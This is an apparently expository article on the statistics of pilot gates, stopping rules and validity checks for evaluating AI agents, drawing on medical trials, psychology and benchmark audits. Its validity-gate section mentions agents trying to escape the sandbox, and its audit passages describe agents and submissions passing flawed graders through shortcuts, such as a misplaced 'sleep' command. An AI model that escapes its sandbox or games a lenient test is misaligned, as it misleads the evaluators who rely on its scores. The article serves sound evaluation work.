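Twenty tasks are too few to rank the two versions. Suppose again that A really solves 50% of tasks and B 40%, and that the graders are accurate. With 20 tasks per version, treating the scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the versions extends about 31 points on either side of the estimate. A ties with or trails B in nearly a third of such pilots, and a gate that requires A to be ahead would stop those studies even though the true gap is the size the laboratory wants to detect.

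A stricter gate also inflates the estimated gap. If the laboratory continues only when A leads by at least 20 points, about 32% of pilots pass, and their average lead is about 28 points, nearly three times the true gap of ten. Using that average, the laboratory would calculate that 49 tasks per version give 80% power, but with the true gap they give about 17%.

*The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (Simonsohn, 2013) describes the same problem with published results, which overestimate effects because journals tend to print only significant findings. With 20 people per group, a difference has to exceed about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.2, the significant estimates in the right direction average nearly 0.8. A laboratory that continues only after a large pilot effect selects for overestimates in the same way.

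*Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (Kraemer et al., 2006) argues that when researchers use pilots to decide whether a study is worthwhile and how large it should be, they will most likely abandon studies worth doing and run the rest with too few participants. The paper still supports running pilots for many other good reasons.

Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, describe one cause of wrong verdicts, which they call follow-up bias. Every team has a maximum sample size it can collect, so it gives up when a pilot underestimates the effect and the main study looks too large, but goes ahead when a pilot overestimates the effect and the study looks manageable. Their simulations produced underpowered main studies even without publication bias. The textbook chapter *Sample Size Justification* gives an example with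 three groups of 25 people, in which the treatment's true effect explains 5.9% of the variance in the outcome. A pilot of this size can easily return an estimate of 1%, which implies a main study of 957 people, when about 160 would be enough to detect the true effect.

The calculated power is unreliable too. *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* (Liu and Yamamoto, 2026), a political science working paper, simulates a pilot of 50 people and a main study of 900, with a true effect of 0.25 standard deviations. The main study's actual power is about 96%. Power estimates from the pilot are about 20 points too low on average, with a standard error of about 35 points, so a single pilot could produce almost any estimate. The direction of the bias depends on the true effect, which nobody knows, and none of the corrections that Liu and Yamamoto tried solved the problem. Of 580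 studies preregistered in 2024 that gave some rationale for their sample size, 84 relied on an effect from a pilot or an earlier study.

Liu and Yamamoto also point out that a rule based on the pilot's significance largely determines the answer before anyone collects data. Suppose a team continues only when the effect is between one and two standard errors, which is promising but not significant. The recommended main sample, for 80% power, then has to be between about two and eight times the pilot's size. (The limits they print are four times smaller, but don't follow from their own sample-size formula.)

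Some trials use the pilot's estimated effect to decide whether to continue anyway. waterBEST, which tests whether fluoridated bottled water prevents tooth decay in young children, has a pilot with 79 children per group. Its protocol, *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth*, advises against a definitive trial if the estimated benefit is zero or less, or if the upper 80% confidence limit falls below a threshold of public-health significance. Otherwise, the researchers will use the pilot's estimate to set the size of the definitive trial. The protocol specifies a clinically significant difference of 1.1 points on an index of tooth decay, with a standard deviation of 7.8. If 1.1 is also the threshold, these rules would reject a treatment with exactly that benefit 20% of the time and pass a treatment with no benefit 48% of the time. When the true benefit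 is 1.1, the pilots that pass overestimate it by about 40% on average, so definitive trials sized from those estimates would tend to be too small.

*The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* argues that researchers can raise the significance level when a pilot is mainly meant to provide preliminary evidence that a treatment works, and it cites proposals of up to 25% for a one-sided test. That may suit a team with many treatments to screen, but even at 25%, the laboratory's pilot would miss a true ten-point gap more than half the time with 20 tasks per version. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, advice from a US government health research centre, lists preliminary testing of the hypothesis and estimating effect sizes for power calculations among the common misuses of pilots.

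Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, argues that researchers may estimate the spread of the outcome from a pilot, because that is an empirical matter, but that the target effect is a matter of judgement. The results of a 20-task pilot therefore shouldn't change the laboratory's target of ten points.

### When pilot data can join the main data

The laboratory has paid for 20 graded tasks and may want to include them in the final analysis. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* (Mellor, Albury and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of pilot in medicine. An external pilot is a separate study whose outcome data stay out of the main analysis, while an internal pilot is the first phase of the main trial and contributes its data to that analysis.

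If the laboratory keeps the pilot data separate and uses 400 new tasks for the main run, the main run's false-positive rate stays at 5% whatever criterion the gate used, because luck in the pilot doesn't affect the new results. The tasks must be new because a model tends to repeat its successes and failures on the same task. If the laboratory went ahead because of a lucky gap in the pilot and then reuses those 20 tasks, some of that luck will carry over into the main results.

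Pooling is safe under stricter conditions. The team has to decide on it beforehand, and the design must not change after the pilot, since data from two different graders or prompts don't measure the same thing. The gate also has to be blind to the difference between the versions. Suppose A and B are really equal. If passing the gate is independent of the measured difference, then

$$P(\text{false positive}\mid\text{pass}) = P(\text{false positive}) = 5\%.$$

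Checks on whether graders recognise planted errors and whether the browser loads both meet this condition. A headroom check on the combined score of A and B nearly meets it, since the combined score gives almost no information about which version is ahead. A headroom check on the baseline alone does not meet it, because the gate removes pilots that scored high by chance. If the true rate is 90%, the pilots that pass average 86%. Pooling those 20 tasks with 380 others lowers the baseline's score by only 0.2 points, but in a main run of 40 tasks in total, the same pilot would lower it by two points and make the other version look better by comparison. *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* (Wilson, Hudson and Brown, 2024) similarly advises care with internal pilots that check something correlated with the final outcome, such as whether patients take their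 treatment.

A gate based on the effect itself can do much more damage. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), in *Pilot-Dropping Backfires*, simulated a researcher studying an effect that doesn't exist. She tests 25 people in each of two conditions, drops the study if the result looks weak, and otherwise adds 75 more per condition and analyses all the data together. If she never drops a pilot, she needs an average of 4,000 participants to obtain one false positive. If she continues only after a significant pilot ($p<0.05$), she needs about 50% more, because she abandons many studies that would have reached significance by chance. They conclude that dropping pilots is an inefficient way to produce false results and not a major worry.

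In the same figures, about 6,000 participants are enough for roughly 104 pilots, of which five become full studies. One of those five is a false positive, so the false-positive rate among completed studies is nearly 20%, compared with 5% without the gate. Cost discourages this practice with human participants, but it is much lower when a script scores a language model's answers. Simmons and colleagues are more concerned about a researcher who adjusts the pilot's analysis until it works and then continues in the same way, since this makes false positives much easier to obtain. A team that tries prompts until A beats B, and then keeps the winning pilot in its data, is doing something very similar.

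Simon's design also includes an early look at the effect and pools the data from both stages, but its cut-offs already account for that look. A laboratory that wants to do this for A and B would need to plan a sequential analysis before running the first task, with cut-offs that account for the early look.

### One cut-off or three zones

With a single cut-off, 18 solved tasks and 19 lead to opposite verdicts, although a difference of one task could easily be due to chance. This is one reason medical pilots use an amber zone between red (stop) and green (go). According to the CONSORT guideline on reporting pilot trials, a strict threshold carries too high a risk of a wrong decision from chance alone.

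Lewis and colleagues give an example in which 34 people should receive a treatment as planned. The trial stops if 17 or fewer do, gets a "go" if at least 26 do, and needs amending if the number falls between. If the true rate of receiving the treatment as planned is exactly 75%, the acceptable level, the trial gets a "go" only about half the time. If there are three independent criteria, each exactly at its acceptable level, and the worst result decides, the trial gets an overall "go" about one time in eight.

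Wilson and colleagues compared a single cut-off with their three-zone rule on a pilot with 30 patients, where a trial is bad if only 50% of patients take their treatment and good if 70% do. With the single cut-off, the trial goes ahead if more than 17 patients take it. This wrongly passes a bad trial 18% of the time and stops a good one 8% of the time. With the three-zone rule, the trial stops at 15 or fewer, goes ahead above 20, and pauses in between. The immediate verdict is wrong only about 2% of the time for both good and bad trials, but about 40% of each land in the middle zone, where someone still has to decide. If that decision is no better than a coin toss, the total error rates are 22% for bad trials and 21% for good ones, both higher than with the single cut-off.

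To achieve lower rates of both errors than the single cut-off, the team would have to be wrong in no more than about 17% of the paused cases. Wilson and colleagues doubt that teams can usually judge this well, because the patient count already contains all the pilot's information about the true rate, unless some related measure adds to it. They still see a use for the middle zone when a team wants to consider other information, such as how well recruitment went, but it requires a larger pilot. In their example, limiting the chance of a clear verdict on a borderline trial to 40% raises the sample from 52 to 98.

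A pilot must be even larger to allow for repairs. If the team knows in advance that a planned change will raise the proportion of patients taking their treatment by 12.5 percentage points, the pilot needs 275 patients to keep the same error rates. But teams often discover problems they had not foreseen, and they can't predict the effect of the repairs. Wilson and colleagues suggest that such a repair may need a second pilot.

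The laboratory can use a middle zone better than most trials can because it can run more tasks. Suppose it continues if the baseline solves at most 16 of 20 tasks and stops if it solves 19 or 20. If the baseline solves 17 or 18, the laboratory runs another 80 tasks and continues only if the total solved is at most 90 out of 100. Under this rule, the 95% baseline passes about 3% of the time, as it would with a fixed pilot of 100 tasks, and the 80% baseline still fails about 7% of the time. The check takes 40 to 47 tasks on average. The team has no discretion over a borderline result because the laboratory decided how to handle it before running the first task.

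## Stopping rules from medicine and psychology, and their use on language models

The calculations so far assume that a team obeys its pass marks. Medical researchers have written pass marks for pilot trials for years, but most treat them as advice. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* (Mellor, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 160 publications from four journals, 123 of them plans for pilots and 37 reports of finished ones. All of them stated progression criteria, the medical term for conditions a pilot should meet before the main trial. Pilots had about four criteria each, most often on recruiting participants (71% of publications) and keeping them in the trial (66%).

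The criteria were single thresholds in 83% of the publications and traffic-light systems in 13%. Nearly three-quarters (116 of 160) gave no reason for their thresholds. Those that gave one usually cited earlier research on a similar question. Without a reason, readers can't tell whether a recruitment target of 70% separates workable trials from unworkable ones or is just a round number.

These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because the review covered only publications with explicit criteria. The reviewers excluded 251 others in which they found none, and 118 that gave only a recruitment or sample size target.

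Of the 37 finished pilots, 17 met all their criteria, 17 missed at least one, and three had unclear reports. All 17 teams whose pilots met every criterion called a main trial feasible or planned to run one, as did 12 of the 17 whose pilots missed at least one, including three of the four whose pilots met none. Nearly all the teams that wanted to proceed planned to change the design first, so a missed criterion usually led to an amendment and rarely to a stop. These are only stated intentions, and of the 30 teams that favoured a main trial, four mentioned funding for it and one gave a starting year.

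It is also unclear how many teams set these criteria before they knew the results. Mellor and colleagues found an earlier protocol or registration for 36 of the finished pilots. Ten of those records had the same criteria as the final report, four had different ones and 22 had none. Some teams may have fixed their criteria in unpublished documents. But for six finished pilots, journal reviewers had complained that the manuscript contained no criteria, so the teams probably added them after seeing the results, which is too late for them to serve as a gate.

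In their 2023 recommendations, Mellor and colleagues endorse much of the flexibility and criticise the poor reporting. They want teams to write criteria as guidelines and to treat a red result as a major problem that needs urgent attention and may have no remedy, but not as an automatic stop. Teams should link criteria to the questions the pilot is meant to answer, justify each threshold and consult people outside the team. They may redefine a criterion during the pilot if the design changes, provided they report why. The final report should list each criterion, its result and what that result means for the main trial. It should also state separately whether a main trial is feasible and whether the team intends to run it, since a feasible trial may lack funding.

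The recommendations draw on four studies of current practice and on workshops with 15 outside stakeholders, and according to the paper they still need evaluation. This evidence doesn't show that flexible teams run better main trials than strict ones. Flexibility is easier to defend in medicine than in AI because a second pilot can take a medical team another year. An AI laboratory can usually run another 20 tasks within days, so requiring a repaired design to pass its own pilot delays it much less.

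### HIP HELPER, a pilot with two red results

*Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)* (Smith, Khoury and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot in five English hospitals. The programme trained patients aged 60 or over together with the relative or friend who would look after them at home, through three one-hour sessions in hospital and three telephone calls after discharge. A comparison group received usual care. The team hoped to recruit 60 pairs and randomised 51 between April 2021 and February 2022.

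The team had set traffic-light limits for five criteria:

| Criterion | Green | Amber | Red | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened patients who are eligible | over 40% | 30–40% | under 30% | 39% |
| Eligible patients who consent to randomisation | over 40% | 20–40% | under 20% | 11% |
| Pairs who receive the programme as assigned | over 70% | 50–70% | under 50% | 48% |
| Caregivers who use the training at home | over 90% | 60–90% | under 60% | not assessable |
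| Participants who mostly receive the other group's treatment | under 5% | 5–10% | over 10% | 0% |

Of the two red results, the one for consent is more convincing. Of 515 eligible patients, 56 consented, and the 95% confidence interval of 8% to 13% lies well below the red limit of 20%. Five pairs then left before randomisation, so the trial randomised only about 10% of eligible patients. The other result, 48%, is 12 pairs out of 25, with an interval of roughly 30% to 67%, and one more pair would have turned it amber.

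The paper's summary table describes the 48% as limited by COVID-19, which had led hospitals to redeploy staff and restrict visits. But the paper lists those disruptions as the reason for only two cases of incomplete treatment, compared with four deaths and four pairs who discontinued. A main trial after the pandemic would probably still lose some pairs to death or discontinuation. The fourth criterion failed because only two caregivers returned their logs. The limits did not cover missing data, so the criterion had no colour.

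Smith and colleagues used the traffic lights as a guide and did not treat red as a signal to stop. They concluded that the programme was acceptable to patients, caregivers and staff, but that the trial design needed changes. Their main recommendation is to return to the original plan of seeking consent from patient and caregiver together. Visiting restrictions had prevented this, and patients approached alone often declined because they did not want to burden their caregiver. They also recommend fewer questionnaires, more help for staff who recruit patients with cognitive impairment, and further work on which parts of the programme are essential.

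The explanation for the low consent rate is plausible because it comes from interviews with the people involved. But consent would have to nearly double to leave the red zone and more than triple to reach green, and the pilot did not test the joint approach. At the pilot's rate, a main trial of 400 pairs would have to screen about 10,000 patients. The paper presents the changes as refinements before a definitive trial and doesn't require a second pilot, as a hard stop would have.

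### Outcome-neutral checks in psychology

Psychologists use a stricter arrangement called the Registered Report. A journal reviews the question, methods and planned analysis before the researchers collect their data. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds. The commitment holds only if the researchers follow the plan and the data pass its quality checks, which are the outcome-neutral checks that Henderson and Chambers recommend.

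Suppose researchers want to know whether a short meditation exercise improves attention. As a positive control, they include a task in which people name the ink colour of printed words. Almost everyone is slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink. If the participants show no such delay, the timing software may be faulty or people may have ignored the instructions, so a finding that meditation makes no difference would mean little. The researchers also check for floor and ceiling effects, psychologists' terms for a lack of headroom at the bottom or top of a scale.

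Such checks are outcome-neutral because their results should be the same whether or not meditation works. A requirement that the meditation group do better would not be outcome-neutral. A ceiling check that requires both groups to score below the maximum could also fail this condition, because it would reject a successful study if meditation raised everyone who tried it to the top score.

When a check fails, the journal can reject the finished paper even though it had committed to publishing it. If the journal does publish it, the researchers can't present a null result as evidence against their hypothesis, because the study didn't test it properly. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to try the checks in a pilot, when they can still change the task.

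A positive control also has to be about as hard to detect as the effect the study is looking for. The delay in naming colours is so large that even a sloppy experiment will probably find it, so finding it is weak evidence that the experiment could detect a small improvement in attention. The laboratory has the same problem when it plants known failures among its graders' work. Any grader will reject a blank file, but an unfinished job with a confident summary is a useful test because that is what fooled the lenient graders.

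Ten failed jobs would be enough to expose careless graders. Suppose graders must reject at least eight of the ten to pass the check. Graders who catch 95% of failures would pass about 99% of the time, while those who catch only 40% would pass about 1% of the time. The check takes ten verdicts, compared with 800 in the main run.

### Stopping a trial halfway

A futility rule stops a run partway through because a decisive result has become unlikely. Unlike a gate on the design, it uses data on the hypothesis. Medical statisticians often base it on conditional power, the probability that the final result will be statistically significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining data.

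Let $t$ be the fraction of the data collected and $Z_t$ the test statistic at that point, which is the measured difference divided by its standard error. Let $\theta$ be the average value the final test statistic would have if the assumed effect were real. With the usual 5% significance level, conditional power is

$$CP = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Z_t\sqrt{t} + \theta(1-t) - 1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a standardised score into a probability. The first term in the numerator is what the existing data contribute to the final statistic, and the second is what the remaining data should add.

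A trial planned for 80% power has a $\theta$ of about 2.8 under the planned effect. If the test statistic is 0.5 halfway through, the chance of a significant final result is about 39% assuming the planned effect is real. Assuming instead that the true effect is the one measured so far, $\theta$ is only about 0.7 and the chance falls to 4%. In the laboratory's main run, with accurate graders and a planned gap of about ten points, a halfway test statistic of 0.5 corresponds to version A leading by 2.5 points after 200 tasks per version.

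The two assumptions lead to very different rules. Suppose the laboratory stops at the halfway point whenever conditional power is below 20%:

| Assumption about the remaining tasks | Stops if A's lead is below | Stops if the true gap is ten points | Stops if there is no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned effect | about 0 points | 2% of runs | 48% of runs |
| Current trend | about 5 points | 15% of runs | 83% of runs |

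Using the current trend to calculate conditional power saves more when there is no gap, but it treats a noisy estimate as the truth. Halfway through, the lead has a standard error of about five points, so a real gap of ten can easily look like four. Some of the runs stopped this way would have become significant, and overall power drops from 80% to about 74%. Using the planned effect hardly reduces power, but it relies on the original guess even when the data contradict it. A compromise is to average conditional power over all the effects that the data leave plausible. With no prior preference among effects, this gives the trial above about a one in ten chance of reaching significance, and I would want that figure before deciding.

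Either form of the futility rule could also stop the laboratory's run too early to show that the two versions are practically equivalent, which would be a useful result. Suppose the run stops after 200 tasks with A ahead by 2.5 points. The 90% confidence interval is about −6 to 11 points, which extends past the ten-point bound, so the laboratory can't claim equivalence. If the run continues to 400 tasks and the lead stays at 2.5 points, the interval narrows to −3 to 8 points and the laboratory can make the claim.

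Stopping for futility cannot create false positives, so a team that overrides such a rule does not raise its false-positive rate. Stopping early to declare success can raise it. A researcher who tests at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the data has about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Group-sequential methods correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, Pocock's version requires the difference to exceed 2.41 standard errors each time instead of 1.96.

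### Sequential testing on benchmarks

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to language models that also read images. Its program scores examples in batches of 100, and after each batch it updates the statistics and checks whether to stop. Reasons to stop include futility, a clear winner, a difference too small to matter and an estimate precise enough for its purpose.

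They tried this on existing results for 206 models from a public leaderboard. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took about a fifth of the examples. The harder task of deciding whether a new model beat an old one by at least two points took 63% of the examples on average across 100 pairs. These tests used a futility rule to stop early when such a gain looked unlikely. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark.

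Part of the saving comes from how the benchmark is scored. The score is an average over several datasets with equal weight, so small, noisy datasets contribute most of the uncertainty. Going from 8,000 examples to all 14,400 narrowed the interval only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Extra examples would narrow it more on a benchmark whose datasets were more similar in size and noise.

Pilditch's tool optstop, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), stops sampling when an estimate is precise, whether or not it is clear which model is better. It tracks a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, for each question and for each combination of model and task. A statistical model pools information across the questions in a task, so the estimate for a question with few repeats also draws on data from the others. In the published tests, sampling stopped once the 97% interval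 was less than five points wide.

A second rule covers estimates that would take too long to reach that target. It fits a line to the recent interval widths and stops sampling when the line is nearly flat, since more data would then add little. Users should know which rule ended a run, because the second can stop it before the estimate reaches the requested precision. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop also multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so sampling continues for longer. This is a safeguard for rare successes, which may be what a test for dangerous capabilities is meant to detect.

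The savings of 57% to 97% mentioned earlier come from nine settings, which paired each of three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten repeats. Pilditch ran all the trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Pooled across settings, the difference was close to zero, although in three of the nine the results were too uncertain to call the shortened and full scores equivalent.

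These results support the claim that early stopping barely changes a score, but the interval may still miss the true score. Pilditch calls the threshold a precision target, not a guarantee of accuracy. In one of his simulations of pass/fail scores, intervals with a nominal 94% coverage contained the true score only about 80% of the time. The savings also depend on having many repeats to cut, so a laboratory that runs each of 400 tasks once has less to save. With continuous scores, sampling stopped after 54 to 142 trials, so many of the 200 questions never ran.

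AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post introducing the tool, suggests that evaluators first apply it to finished data, then have it record when it would stop during a full run, and only then let it stop anything. The first two steps don't shorten the evaluation, but they let a team compare the estimate from stopping early with the full estimate on its own tasks.

### Confidence sequences and e-processes

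An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. If the researcher watches the interval and stops when it looks good, the coverage can be much lower. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the interval after each answer and stop for any reason without losing that guarantee.

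One way to build such a sequence uses imaginary bets. Take a candidate value for a model's success rate, say 50%. A gambler who doubts it starts with one unit of money and bets on each answer at odds that would be fair if 50% were correct. If $x_s$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $m$ is the candidate value and $\lambda_s$ is the size of the bet, the gambler's wealth after $t$ answers is

$$W_t(m) = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_s(x_s-m)\big).$$

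At fair odds nobody can expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality a gambler who starts with one unit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 therefore makes the candidate value implausible. With $\lambda_s=1$ and $m=0.5$, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each failure halves it. Eight successes in a row bring it to 25.6, which rules out the candidate value of 50%. The 95% confidence sequence consists of all the candidate values that no gambler has yet ruled out. The record of wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence. If the candidate value is correct, the expected value of an e-process is at most one, no matter when the researcher stops.

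*CELEUS* (2026), a preprint, uses e-processes to reduce the amount of grading. It assumes that a model has already answered every question in a large pool and that grading the answers is the expensive part. A smaller model helps predict which answers are wrong. The method then sends the most informative answers for grading and corrects the estimate for their unequal chances of being chosen. It stops when the interval around the estimate is five points wide.

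On three classification datasets, *CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer checked answers than a standard e-process that picked answers at random. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the median number of checked answers fell from 8,144 to 3,242. The preprint also tested an earlier method, Cer-Eval, on synthetic data. When Cer-Eval stopped, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16% of the time, compared with about 2% for *CELEUS*.

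Since graders are the laboratory's main expense, this looks like the right kind of saving, but its pool of 400 tasks is small compared with the preprint's datasets, which had between 68,000 and 128,000 questions. *CELEUS* widens its interval to allow for the pool being only a sample of possible questions. With the preprint's settings and 400 tasks, that allowance alone is about seven points on each side, even after the graders have checked everything. The laboratory could drop the allowance if it only wanted to know how a version performs on those 400 tasks.

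Choosing test questions strategically may not always be worth the effort. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences that use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right. On several synthetic datasets, no rule for choosing questions was best in every case, and random selection was often competitive. The predictions helped less when the new model differed from earlier ones. The paper is preliminary, but its results suggest that a laboratory testing an unusual model should start with random sampling.

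### Why none of these rules detects a broken grader

All these methods measure how uncertain a score is, but they don't check whether the grading behind it is correct. *CELEUS* accepts verdicts from a human or another language model, and its guarantee covers the average of those verdicts, whether or not they are right. Arviv and colleagues used a small language model to score the answers in their study, so their 80% saving applies to reaching a result based on that model's scores.

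A broken grader can make a run look more efficient, because extreme scores vary less and precision rules therefore stop sooner. If a grader passes everything, a betting-based test that always stakes the maximum on a pass needs only 59 verdicts to rule out every success rate below 95%. If the browser tool is down and every task fails, optstop's safeguard requires more trials, but those fail too.

Futility rules have the same weakness. When graders pass 60% of failures, a real ten-point gap between versions appears as four points. A rule based on the current trend would then stop about half the runs at the halfway point, compared with 15% when the graders are accurate. In each stopped run, the laboratory would save 400 verdicts but would probably conclude, wrongly, that the versions do not differ.

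Settings other than the grader can cause this too. AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what newer models can do as agents. If the budget cuts a model off before it finishes, repeated runs precisely estimate its success rate under that limit, which may be much lower than its success rate with a larger budget. Sequential rules therefore save samples but can't replace the validity check, which needs evidence other than the scores.

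### Spotify's evaluation funnel

Spotify gets some of that outside evidence from its users. *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, a post on the company's engineering blog, describes a two-stage funnel. Language models first judge whether a proposed product change does what its designers intended, for example whether recommendations fit the user. Spotify then drops weak candidates and puts the rest through an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares how they behave.

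The second stage catches problems the first doesn't measure. Teams at Spotify roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary measures, such as crash rates or the length of listening sessions. According to the post, no earlier evaluation had flagged those problems. The company ships a positive result from only about 12% of A/B tests, though by its own count it learns something valid from around 64%.

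This funnel is looser than a gate as defined here, because the post gives no pass marks and the first stage tests the product change, not the design of the A/B test. Most usefully, Spotify recommends running the language-model judge on the data from the A/B test afterwards, to see whether the version the judge rated higher also did better with users. If it did not, the judge may be rewarding something that users do not care about.

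The post claims that the first stage raises the success rate of later tests, but gives no figures from before and after it was introduced. The comparison with users also covers only candidates that reached an A/B test. A good idea that the judge wrongly rejected leaves no user data, so the company could find a false stop only by testing a few rejected candidates. The laboratory could do the same by occasionally running a small main experiment after a failed pilot and using the result only to evaluate the gate, not to choose between A and B.

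## Environment validity: what audits of AI tests found

The laboratory can check its scores with a six-step validity gate that combines positive controls with a close look at what agents do inside the test. The first three steps need no model. The fourth tests the sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and has to come before any agent runs.

| Step | Faults it catches | Response to a failure |
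|---|---|---|
| 1. Submit correct work | Impossible tasks, broken tools, graders that reject good answers | Hard stop |
| 2. Submit nothing | Tasks that give credit for no work | Hard stop |
| 3. Submit plausible wrong work | Lenient tests and graders | Hard stop |
| 4. Try to break out of the sandbox | Access to the answers or to outside systems | Hard stop after a single escape |
| 5. Run and grade the same tasks again | Unstable tools, inconsistent grading | More repeats, unless a tool is broken |
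| 6. Read the transcripts | Shortcuts and memorised answers | Hard stop if the result depends on how the team scores them |

After a hard stop, the laboratory can repair or drop the faulty tasks and repeat the check. If 30% of the 400 tasks rejected all correct work and the laboratory left them in, the ten-point gap between A and B would shrink to seven points, and the power of the main run would fall from 82% to 57%. Dropping the faulty tasks would raise the power to about 67%, and repairing them would restore it to 82%.

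### Correct, empty and wrong submissions

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist for tests of AI agents and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the scoring, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

One of the ten was τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer only checks that the database has not changed. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. Leaving the ticket alone is the right outcome, so a laboratory could keep such tasks if it also required the agent to explain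 the refusal. If it can't do that, it should report the do-nothing score beside every model's score.

For a memory test, the equivalent of an empty submission is a run without the information the model needs. Lencevicius (2026) preregistered a gate of this kind in *When the Harness Decides Success*, a single-author preprint on agents that lose facts when their software trims the conversation. When the prompt repeated the necessary fact just before the question, the model answered correctly in all 160 episodes. Without the fact, it answered correctly in 19 of 160 (11.9%), close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options and below the preregistered limit of 20%.

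That limit applied to all 160 episodes combined, although they covered eight types of task with 20 episodes each. If one type had leaked the answer in half its episodes, the overall rate would have been only about 16%, and the gate would have passed. A separate limit for each type would need to be loose, because the rate varies a lot by chance across only 20 episodes. One type had six correct guesses out of 20, and the chance that at least one of the eight types would do that well by luck is about 9%.

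In *PRODUCTWEBBENCH*, a preprint on agents that modify existing websites, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their scoring checks with correct, empty and wrong submissions before evaluating any model. All 479 reference solutions passed, and all 479 deliberately wrong ones failed. The wrong solutions had plausible errors, such as a button that looks right but does nothing, or a page that overflows at one screen size. Empty submissions, which leave the website untouched, never passed every check on the 234 tasks where the team could test them. These results were partly guaranteed, because a task enters the benchmark only after its correct solution passes and its wrong ones fail. Wu and colleagues also note that the results don't measure how accurately the checks score real submissions, which can be wrong in ways the team didn't anticipate.

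Testing the graders with wrong submissions would have exposed several of the faults that Zhu and colleagues found. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, varied the values in each program's inputs but not the inputs' shape or memory layout, and it overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, treated a "sleep" command in the database log as proof of one kind of attack. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even if the command never ran, which inflated scores by 32.5%.

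The check with correct submissions also has to be recent. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke because live websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 points. A laboratory whose tasks use live websites should therefore repeat step 1 immediately before the main run, even if everything worked in the pilot.

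### Consistent graders can be consistently wrong

Grading the same work twice reveals chance errors, which extra repeats can average out, but not mistakes the grader makes every time. For the single-author preprint *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of a newer version of τ-bench and had a language model judge the transcripts. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes.

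That disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer was wrong, so two people labelled 120 of the episodes. In 11 of these, the agent had made a change the rules did not allow, such as cancelling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed 10 or all 11, depending on what information it received. A simple check for whether the database had changed in a task that called for no change caught all 11.

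A stronger judge still passed six of the 11 incorrect episodes. When Im gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. This judge would have passed a validity check that contained only incorrect work. The laboratory therefore needs separate pass marks for the correct and incorrect jobs it plants among its graders' work.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

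SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems taken from public software projects. Each problem is a bug report or request, and a model passes if its code change passes the tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Zhu and colleagues criticized the benchmark's tests for letting some wrong solutions pass, but gave its task setup full marks, partly because the developers' fix served as a reference solution.

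In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many of the benchmark's tests reject correct work. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the developers' own solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

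The developers' fix passes all the tests because the developers wrote the tests for it. Using that fix as the reference solution therefore shows that the task is possible, but not that the tests accept other correct answers. To check whether they do, the laboratory needs a second solution from someone who has seen only the task description.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least about 16% of the full set, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. This selection also leaves out most tasks with overly lenient tests, because such tests rarely cause a model to fail. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks without a correct fix.

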